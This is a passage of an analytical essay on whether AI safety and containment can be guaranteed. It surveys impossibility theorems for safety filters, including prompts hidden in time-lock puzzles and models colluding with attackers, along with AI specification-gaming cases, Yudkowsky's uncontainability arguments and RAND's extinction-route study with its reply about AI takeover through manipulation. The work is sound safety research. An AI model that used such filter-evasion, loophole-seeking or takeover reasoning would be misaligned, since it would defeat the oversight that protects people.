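The proof has very little to do with harm or intelligence. If we replace the harmful act with playing a tune, the same four steps show that no program can tell which programs will ever play a tune. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary phone software raises the same problem. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, they write, yet people open apps every day and it hasn't happened. They doubt that this practical confidence carries over to a superintelligence, because learning systems adapt and are harder to predict. They may well be right, but that is a judgement about AI systems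 that the theorem does not support.

Step 3 is also in tension with the paper's title, because it assumes that a program cut off from the world harms nobody, and isolation is what many people mean by containing an AI. The paper argues elsewhere that a real box would be unsafe, since a superintelligence that can talk to its keepers might manipulate them. This is a serious worry, but it is about people and would be just as serious if the halting problem were decidable.

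### What the theorem leaves possible

Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy that stops every harmful run and allows every harmless one. The theorem does not apply to a defender who is willing to block some harmless runs. Such a defender could use a checker that answers "proved safe", "proved harmful" or "unknown", and run only the programs it proves safe. No harmful program gets through as long as the proofs describe the real world correctly.

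A checker that catches every dangerous program must also refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it refused only a finite number, somebody could add those to it as a list of exceptions, and it would become the perfect checker that cannot exist. But the theorem doesn't show whether anybody wants to run the refused programs. Programmers can also write their code so that a proof of its harmlessness is easy to find.

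Even when no method works for all programs, a proof about a particular program may still be possible. The busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and finding busy beavers is undecidable in general. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and researchers had been unable to determine whether about 40 others ever stop. They argued that if such small programs are this hard to judge, an arbitrary superintelligence must be harder. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a machine-checked proof that the best known five-state program was the busy beaver. The general problem remains undecidable, but engineers choose what they build, so they don't need a method that works on arbitrary programs.

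Defenders can accept some errors instead. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that approximate checks could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. The bounded-risk claim requires only a small enough error rate. But that rate is an average over many programs, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a determined actor who picks a program because the check gets it wrong.

Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but this exception is useless in practice. A computer with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a checker could in principle wait to see which happens. But a program with only 1,000 bits of memory might take 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits.

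### Machine-checked proofs of 123 libraries

Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement, now works on a wider range of programs than Alfonseca and colleagues thought. They expected little from it because they believed it worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, but this work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

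The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try them all. The proofs cover every route to one kind of failure, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

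Nobody has to trust Claude for this to work, because a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, checked the proofs. They are too long for any person to read. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion. As *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains, a proof checker is a small piece of code that rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense along the way. Even a hostile AI could do the work, while few other safeguards that depend on AI would still hold if the AI were hostile.

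The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. EconoTimes notes that they do not show the libraries to be free of other bugs. Claude had to repair some of the code first, and it could not find a proof for every test. Bugs can also occur in underlying software that a proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzz-testing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, which the program needed to run.

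These properties are much narrower than "does no harm". A compression library that never crashes will still compress a recipe for nerve gas. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that one needs a property before one can verify it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what to prove and choosing the right model. A programmer can put "never writes outside its own memory" into symbols because it describes a machine. Harm happens to people, so proving an AI model's answers harmless would require a mathematical definition of harm and a mathematical model of everyone who might act on the answers, and nobody has either.

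Formal verification is more promising for the environment that contains an AI system than for the system itself. It can address the claim that a program in a sealed environment cannot send data to the network, because that claim is about a machine. The proof would not cover an operator who carries a message out.

### Filters that judge meaning

Many safeguards on AI models are filters, which judge text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that this text is often a program, since language models read and write code. Rice's theorem therefore implies that no filter can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permissible. They acknowledge that the result does not strictly hold for real computers, which have limited memory, but think it reflects a real difficulty. Virus scanners face the same difficulty whenever a program's writer is trying to mislead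 them. A filter could refuse all code that it can't analyse, but it would then refuse some honest programmers' code too.

Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about outputs relies on the fact that a text can mean different things to different readers, and it does not need unlimited memory. For example, an innocent postcard can carry a secret between two people who have agreed on a code. The theorem requires a filter that forbids a text to also forbid every coded version the user can decode. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code and that the filter has no information about which codes the user knows. Any permitted text could then be a coded version of a forbidden one, so the filter can meet the requirement only by permitting everything or permitting nothing.

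This standard is so demanding that a post office could not deliver any letters under it. It also counts some codes that already contain all the dangerous content. If "good morning" stands for a complete bomb design in a codebook, the codebook already contains the design, so a model that writes "good morning" has given the owner nothing. The theorem matters when the model supplies the dangerous content as well as the disguise. In that case, a filter that also reads the request may find evidence of misuse there, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't cover filters that consider inputs and outputs together.

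Their other argument, that harmless parts can add up to something harmful, also applies to those filters and is probably more important. They trace the idea to Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots may not injure a human being. He described several robots that together poisoned a person, though each did something that seemed innocent to it. A filter that judges each request separately can likewise miss the harm that several requests do in combination.

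How much this helps an attacker depends on who supplies the plan, which includes knowing which parts to ask for and how to fit them together. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that supplies only letters of the alphabet. Its user can spell out anything but must already know the whole text, so the model provides no uplift. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to make and also have many ordinary uses, because the attacker then gains a lot from each part and there is little reason for a filter to block it.

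Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat preventing misuse as a computer security problem, because that field has long managed unsolvable problems by controlling access and monitoring users. They also describe a filter that could come with a guarantee. It permits only inputs and outputs that the developer has approved in advance, and the developer would also have to check every combination of them. This would turn the model into a large lookup table and remove most of its usefulness.

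### Filters weaker than the model they guard

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing time than the model. This is normal, because a very large filter would be slow and expensive. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, and notes that models such as GPT-5 are significantly larger.

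Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but take a set amount of computing to open. In the version that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the sender multiplies two large primes to get *n* and picks a random number *r*. The key to the message is the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. The sender can compute this remainder quickly because they know the primes. As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to start with *r* and square *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

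The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist and that innocent users send a wide variety of prompts. Under these assumptions, for some language model, a source can produce harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones, because the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not. Refusing every doubtful prompt gets around Alfonseca's theorem but fails here, because the filter would have to refuse everyone.

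Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, and Ball and colleagues note that quantum algorithms break some proposed versions, including Rivest's. A bigger limitation is that they designed the model in the theorem to fail. It has a mode in which it looks for sealed instructions and carries them out. They conceded in 2025 that this behaviour may be contrived, and added in 2026 that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good answer to a regulator who wants a guarantee covering all models, but it doesn't show how often filters fail on the models people actually use.

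In two further theorems in the 2025 paper, the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this cooperation defeats even a filter with far more computing time than the model. These results apply better to a misaligned AI than to ordinary misuse, where the model has no reason to cooperate with the attacker.

A filter could also rewrite prompts to try to destroy any hidden message while keeping the meaning. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, but their proof covers only kinds of editing that some digital watermark would survive, and no known watermark survives every kind.

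Their theorem about outputs applies even to filters that run longer than the model. They construct both the model and a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can compute. This measure represents cases in which an answer's effects become clear only with time. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They say that building an output filter is trivial when harm is easy to recognize.

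None of these theorems covers a filter that can inspect the model's weights, and the theorem about prompts also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a filter that strong would itself need checking. They make the same objection to Yoshua Bengio's proposal to guard powerful AI agents with a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but pursues no goals. Bengio accepts that the guard must be as intelligent as the agent, and they ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if a trustworthy one that capable exists. One possible answer is that people want agents to carry out tasks, which a system that only explains cannot do. Ball and colleagues therefore prove only that no outside filter can come with a guarantee for every model, which is a narrower claim than the one in their title, that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment.

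Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* describes another proof, by a researcher named Vassilev, which draws on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal theories. It concludes that for any set of guardrails there is a prompt that makes the model ignore them, but it gives attackers no method for finding one. This refutes the all-routes claim but leaves the bounded-risk claim open, because a prompt that nobody can find does no harm.

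### Intent is not in the text

Suppose that a filter had unlimited computing power, full access to the model and a perfect understanding of every text. It would still fail when an attacker and a defender, such as a criminal and a network engineer, send the same request word for word. A rule that looks only at the words has to treat them alike. In terms of odds,

odds of an attacker after reading = odds before reading × (chance that an attacker sends this text ÷ chance that a defender does)

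If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a text, the ratio of those probabilities is 1, and reading the text doesn't help tell which kind of person sent it. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question and 10 of them are attackers. Answering everyone helps all 10 attackers, while refusing everyone turns away 990 defenders. Refusing half of them at random stops 5 attackers and turns away 495 defenders, on average.

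Tools for finding bugs have always had this problem. When fuzz testing was new, people worried that it would help attackers find flaws faster, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did. Defenders now rely on it. The tests that Claude turned into proofs came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz-testing open-source software. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest here, expects language models to follow the same pattern, perhaps favouring attackers at first but defenders in the long run.

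The two senders differ in ways the text doesn't show, so companies have begun to check who is asking. The Next Web reports that Anthropic lets vetted security professionals use Claude without guardrails for work such as vulnerability research, and that OpenAI offers similar access to its model GPT-5.5-Cyber. If vetting turned away nine attackers in ten and one defender in ten, it would admit 891 defenders and one attacker from the thousand people above. No filter on the text could do nearly as well. But vetting can only cover what people have done so far, and an engineer who passes honestly may decide to attack a year later.

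## Whether a more capable agent's options can be listed in advance

Vetting works, to the extent that it does, because the people doing it have a fair idea of what a human criminal might try. They would have no such idea about an agent far more capable than themselves. To support the claim that every route to misuse is blocked, a defender must either list every route or find a reason that also covers the unlisted ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence, argues that any such list will be incomplete for an agent like this. In 2025, the American research organization RAND drew up a short list of routes to see whether AI could drive humanity extinct.

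### Tic-tac-toe on paper and across a table

Players can fill the nine squares of tic-tac-toe in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. Anyone who knows the basic strategy can hold a perfect player to a draw, and a superintelligence would do no better because no better move exists.

This is true of the game on paper. In a real match, the opponent is a person who can be hurt, and the machine is a physical object. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines a machine that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. The same agent may be uncontainable in one domain and containable in another. A beginner can't imagine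 everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on what he calls rich domains, which have too many possible strategies for us to search and no known rule that lets us exclude the outcome in question. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, lists ways to win a real game of chess, including bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them, switching the pieces while they look away and paying off the referees. The article says that "almost all" is vague and makes the more modest claim that any superintelligence able to do more than prove theorems has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable. It also notes that not every influence is usable. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but we don't expect an AI to be able to steer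 the Moon by throwing pebbles.

Something like Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe example happened in 1997, when students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that an evolutionary search produced a program that opened by playing on an extremely distant square. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

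*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also includes a precedent for the radio among its 26 cases of unexpected solutions. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal, and deliberately left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. One result scored almost perfectly but didn't oscillate stably. It was using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. In another case, software agents learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II left the area where the researchers' program controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over the fighting.

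These systems were no cleverer than their designers, but they searched places where the designers hadn't looked. Yudkowsky says this is enough to make a system unpredictable, even if it is less competent than a human overall. The cases are good evidence that experts overlook routes in small, artificial settings they built themselves, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because Dharna and colleagues collected surprises and left out the uneventful runs. The researchers could also safely look at what had gone wrong and fix it afterwards, because a failure wasted only some computer time.

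### The sketch of an air conditioner

Strong cognitive uncontainability is the harder case, in which we wouldn't recognize the agent's plan as a good one even if we saw it. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might think of running cold river water over the surfaces, and would understand anyone who suggested it, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner. The version in *strong uncontainability* has a tenth-century observer, who doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. Thinking harder about the sketch wouldn't supply these facts.

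If a superintelligence stood in this relation to us, a list of dangerous plans would fail, and so would a reviewer who approves any plan that looks harmless. A stricter reviewer could still reject every plan they don't understand, just as the medieval householder can refuse to have the strange box in the house. The householder would be safe from the box but would stay hot. Similarly, a checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe also rejects some safe programs.

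There are two main reasons to think that we are in the householder's position. One is that some domains, above all human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and the ways people have found to manipulate each other have often been surprising. The other is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, even though they belonged to the same species, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws of nature.

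The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because later generations learn about limits as well as options. An engineer today knows that an air conditioner cannot cool a house without putting heat somewhere else, which a medieval householder did not know. Knowing more physics therefore lets us rule out some plans that the householder would have had to take seriously.

### Forbidding one plan at a time

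Defenders could forbid each bad plan when they see it, without trying to list them all in advance. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that the agent's next plan will often be very similar to the one they just forbade.

Its example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As its abilities grow, it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. It switches to cocaine. They extend the penalty to every prohibited drug, and it starts planning research into a new one. They forbid it to drug people by force, and it plans to build a separate machine that will do so, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements for heroin. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and everything seems fine. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains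 to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit.

Plans similar to a high-scoring plan usually score well for the same reason. If 100 plans score within 1 per cent of the best one and the programmers forbid 50 of them, the AI can choose one of the other 50 and lose at most 1 per cent of its score. The loss can be larger only if the programmers forbid all 100.

According to the article, the problem is foreseeable when the AI chooses plans for their results, the domain is rich, and the programmers can't state exactly what they value. As an abstract game, tic-tac-toe isn't a rich domain. If we forbid a player to take the centre, we can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them serves the same purpose. Chemistry is much harder to check because the boundary between molecules that poison people and molecules that don't is enormously complicated, even though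 "poisonous" is a single word.

The article's evidence from human behaviour is the familiar pattern that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to a slightly different one that obeys the letter of the new law. The evidence from AI is more mixed. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalized leaving it. Later the seekers learned to surf on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the enclosing walls. Closing one loophole had left others open, but the new tricks used different flaws in the simulator and were hardly variations on the first. Sometimes a patch does work. An agent learning to play Pokémon earned points for seeing new things, and stood watching animated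 flowers and water because the picture kept changing. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began exploring the map.

In the discussion below the Arbital article, a commenter named Paul agrees with the reasoning but doubts that it matters much. He thinks no reasonable person will build a powerful AI that maximizes some quantity minus a list of penalties, because the design is obviously hopeless. The reply is that advanced systems will probably end up maximizing something over a rich space of plans, whatever their designers intended. They don't resolve the disagreement, which matters because the argument has much less force against a system that doesn't search for the best-scoring plan.

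A determined human actor meets the first condition by definition. But the actor's next best plan may be much worse, as it was for the al-Qaeda members whom the memo told to make do with available weapons. How much a ban achieves therefore depends on how much worse the next plan is, which defenders usually can't measure in a rich domain.

Arbital recommends letting an AI use only kinds of strategy that people have approved, rather than trying to rule out all the bad ones it might think of. This approach doesn't require a complete list of dangers, but it has the same drawbacks as a filter that permits only pre-approved text.

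### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to turn the intuition behind uncontainability into a theorem. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its goals. The proof takes three steps:

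1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The idea is older than the proof. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making them. The article limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. A reader objects that someone with no talent for chess could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. That would take impossibly long, but the objection shows that the principle concerns what people can foresee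 at a useful speed without a machine's help.

Yampolskiy's proof rules out a person who can predict everything, but not one who can predict nearly everything, or only the things that matter for safety. He accepts that statistical prediction remains possible and that AI can be made safer. His conclusion that unpredictability will always make perfectly safe AI impossible doesn't follow from the proof. A good chess program is unpredictable in his sense but harmless, because none of the moves it might make is dangerous. To get from unpredictable to unsafe, he would have to show that the system can take at least one harmful action and that nothing else rules that action out. He quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks the laws of physics could exclude some possibilities even in a world dominated by AI.

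You can expect to lose to a good opponent even when you can't predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that the move has an advantage you missed, whereas you would consider the same move a blunder if RandomBlue made it.

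Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely on this difference in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Adler's review, they call the exact path to disaster a "hard call" and the endpoint an "easy call". Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt, even though nobody can follow the molecules. In the same way, we can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat us without being able to say how.

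The chess prediction is easy because we know the rules and both sides start with the same pieces. With only a king, Stockfish could never win, however well it played, because a lone king can't give checkmate. So the analogy doesn't establish what machines, money, allies and time a superintelligence would have. Lawfare's review lists three questions that the book doesn't settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

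### RAND's three routes to extinction

In RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat by trying to disprove it. Vermeer (2025), the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would want to, and set aside any lesser disaster, including the collapse of civilization.

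They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

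A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality. The main obstacle would then be reaching the communities that isolate themselves once they see what is happening. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely and did not rule it out.

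Some industrial gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide could not, because they trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred megatons would be enough, which is less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of the team's hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental.

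RAND concluded that none of the three would plausibly cause extinction unless somebody intended it, and that even then the attacker would have to overcome major constraints. An AI would need all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
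- the ability to keep running without human maintainers, since it would have to hunt down survivors after the power stations had lost their staff.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce warhead numbers, restrict the gases and improve pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI or a person.

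The study gives less reassurance about containment than its sceptical tone suggests. It ruled out only one of the three routes. It also counted an attack as successful only if it caused extinction, so a pathogen that left 800,000 survivors would be a failure, even though it would kill more than six times as many people as Bostrom's threshold for devastation requires. The study also notes that an attacker might combine methods, for example by aiming nuclear weapons at places a pandemic had spared.

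The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* covers eight weapons technologies that advanced AI could enhance. It considers bioweapons and cyberattacks near-term risks, and places autonomous drones, automated strategic command, faster weapons research, advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons further off. Only pathogens and nuclear weapons are clearly on RAND's list too.

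Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from this kind of overlap. If they mark eight fish, and two of the next three they catch have marks, then the eight are probably about two-thirds of the total, which makes twelve. In the same way, two lists of eight and three routes with two in common suggest twelve routes, of which the lists contain nine. This estimate is unreliable because the samples are tiny and the two studies had different purposes. A more important flaw here is that the method can't count routes that people wouldn't think of, since people wrote both lists.

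### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that studies threats of human extinction, published a reply to RAND the following month. It argued that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that showing those three are difficult doesn't rule out others. In the Observatory's view, RAND's researchers had in effect tried to predict what something much smarter than them would do.

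The Observatory's other objection is that RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to resist, whereas conquerors usually take control first. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI might likewise take control with little or no violence, by manipulating what people believe or by hiring them with stolen money. It could then cause human extinction by any method and at any speed, and might have billions of years to do so.

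RAND's conditions would matter less for an AI that was already in charge. Having to survive without human maintainers is a serious obstacle to an AI that must strike quickly, but an AI in charge could have people maintain it while they built the robots that would replace them. It would also have much less need to hide. It might not need the objective of causing extinction, since people have wiped out many species as a side effect of clearing land. RAND's finding that extinction requires intent applies to the three scenarios it studied, and the Observatory describes a different one.

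The example of Rotterdam supports the reply less well than the percentage suggests. A large army had already invaded the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and the Dutch surrendered to both. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. The occupation also ended after five years because people outside the country were able to fight back. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no such outsiders, but gaining that control would be a much larger achievement than making one country surrender. The Observatory admits that all this is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

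If its argument is right that extinction usually comes after a loss of control, defenders can concentrate on preventing that loss and don't have to foresee how an AI would use its power afterwards. They would still have to identify the ways people could lose control, and that list is open-ended too.

### What would put a bound on unknown options

An appeal to options that nobody has thought of can prove too much. If "it would think of something" were a sufficient argument, it would show that a superintelligence can win at tic-tac-toe on paper, or turn lead into gold in a test tube. The argument also can't be refuted, because whenever a critic rules out one option, a defender can reply that there must be another. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this kind of criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares, saying that their book lacks the evidence its title calls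 for. Yudkowsky's Arbital articles do, however, exempt domains that are small or well understood. The possibility of unknown options is a sound reason to distrust a list, but showing that an agent could achieve a particular outcome also requires the premise that nothing rules the outcome out.

To rule out an outcome, a defender needs a limit that covers every route to it, including the unlisted ones. A conserved quantity can provide such a limit. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the number of protons, so no sequence of reactions can turn lead into gold, however skilled the chemist. This limit holds only for chemistry. A particle accelerator can knock protons out of a nucleus, so a defender who relied on the limit would also have to keep the agent away from accelerators. Physics sets other limits on what any agent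 can do, but no known conservation law prevents an agent from killing people.

*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) asks whether human mathematics is deeply limited because people formulate it in human language. If it is, even a bound like this one might have an exception we can't conceive of. But this doubt applies equally to every belief we have, so it gives a defender no reason to prefer one safeguard to another.

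A chokepoint limits an agent's options if every route passes through it. Because of nuclear physics, an atomic bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so guarding those materials also protects against bomb designs that nobody has drawn yet. RAND's four conditions may also be chokepoints, but the case for them is weaker, because RAND derived them from three scenarios and the Observatory's scenario bypasses at least one of them. There is a stronger case for treating an AI's need for computers and electricity as a chokepoint, since no program runs without hardware, but it is useful only while somebody else can switch the hardware off.

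The remaining possibility is to make the domain small enough to search. The Arbital article on rich domains gives the example of an AI that can only prove theorems in standard set theory. Suppose a separate program checks each proof and people see only whether it passed. Ten questions then allow 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the people asking could consider in advance what they would do with each. Such a machine can't bribe anyone through its answers, but it also can't cure anyone or run a company. Its designers would also have to be sure that it could affect the world only through those answers, which Bird and Layzell might have assumed about their circuit. *Strong uncontainability* concerns how confident anyone could reasonably be of having contained an AI, under the best conditions, in a sealed computer with no rich channel to the outside, and whether the answer is nearer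 20 per cent or 80 per cent, which would still leave a one-in-five chance that the seal had failed.

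## Limits on any agent from physics, chaos and computation

No chemist, however clever, can turn lead into another element, because chemical reactions can't change the number of protons in an atom. If similar limits blocked every route to mass harm, defenders could rely on them without having to guess what a superintelligence might think of. People have looked for such limits in physics, in chaos, which makes some events unpredictable, and in computation, where some problems seem to take impossibly long to solve. The limits they have found are mostly real, but an agent can often reach its goal without running into them.

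### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that any error in measuring that state eventually ruins the forecast. Heninger (2023) worked through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 cm. A ball moves at constant speed, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

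Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and they bounce off in directions that differ by at least 2*d* ÷ *R*. By the time they have crossed to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

(2*L* ÷ *R*) × *d* = 5*d*

Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of one may miss it.

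Thinking harder doesn't help the player, because the geometry is easy and the only difficulty is measurement. Better instruments help only a little. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can forecast about three bounces, and making the measurement a million times finer, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more. Past that point, quantum mechanics limits the forecast, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

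Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the same reasoning to things a superintelligence might want to predict. Weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages when forecasting more than about ten days ahead. Single neurons can also behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences in this way, but Heninger and Johnson think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable in principle. If it is, even a superintelligence would struggle to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

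### Steering instead of predicting

The pinball calculation is correct for a player who does nothing after launching the ball. If the player can nudge the ball after every bounce and place it to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error grows to about half a millimetre before the next nudge shrinks it again, and the ball can keep bouncing indefinitely. Engineers keep unstable aircraft in the air in much the same way. Some unstable systems can be stabilised without measurement. For example, a rod standing upright on a pivot will stay up if the pivot vibrates fast enough.

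Heninger concedes that professional players avoid the chaos by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back. He still sees a limit on skill, because the players have to avoid part of the board. But that barely limits a player who can score for hours without going near the three disks.

People have built cities and eradicated smallpox while living with the same weather and unpredictable neighbours that a superintelligence would face. If chaos were enough to stop an agent from achieving much, it should have stopped them too. A defender relying on chaos would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable parts of the world, and nobody has shown that.

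Attackers usually need to predict less than builders do. Someone who only wants a ball off a table doesn't need to predict its path, and someone who releases a pathogen doesn't need to know who will catch it. Manipulation can work the same way. If an agent writes to 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of agreeing to help, it has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of recruiting at least one, and it doesn't need to know in advance who that will be. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events are not.

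An agent that can act only once, and can't see or correct what follows, cannot reliably bring about a particular distant event that depends on a chaotic process. Defenders can therefore make chaos a greater obstacle by cutting off the agent's feedback, for example by never letting it learn what happened after its last answer. But an agent without feedback is also much worse at useful work, and defenders face the same chaos when they try to forecast the effects of the agent's actions.

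### What NP-hardness limits

The argument from computation starts with problems that seem to take far too long for any computer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A program can instantly check all 44,850 pairs in a given group of 300, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one. With three billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits.

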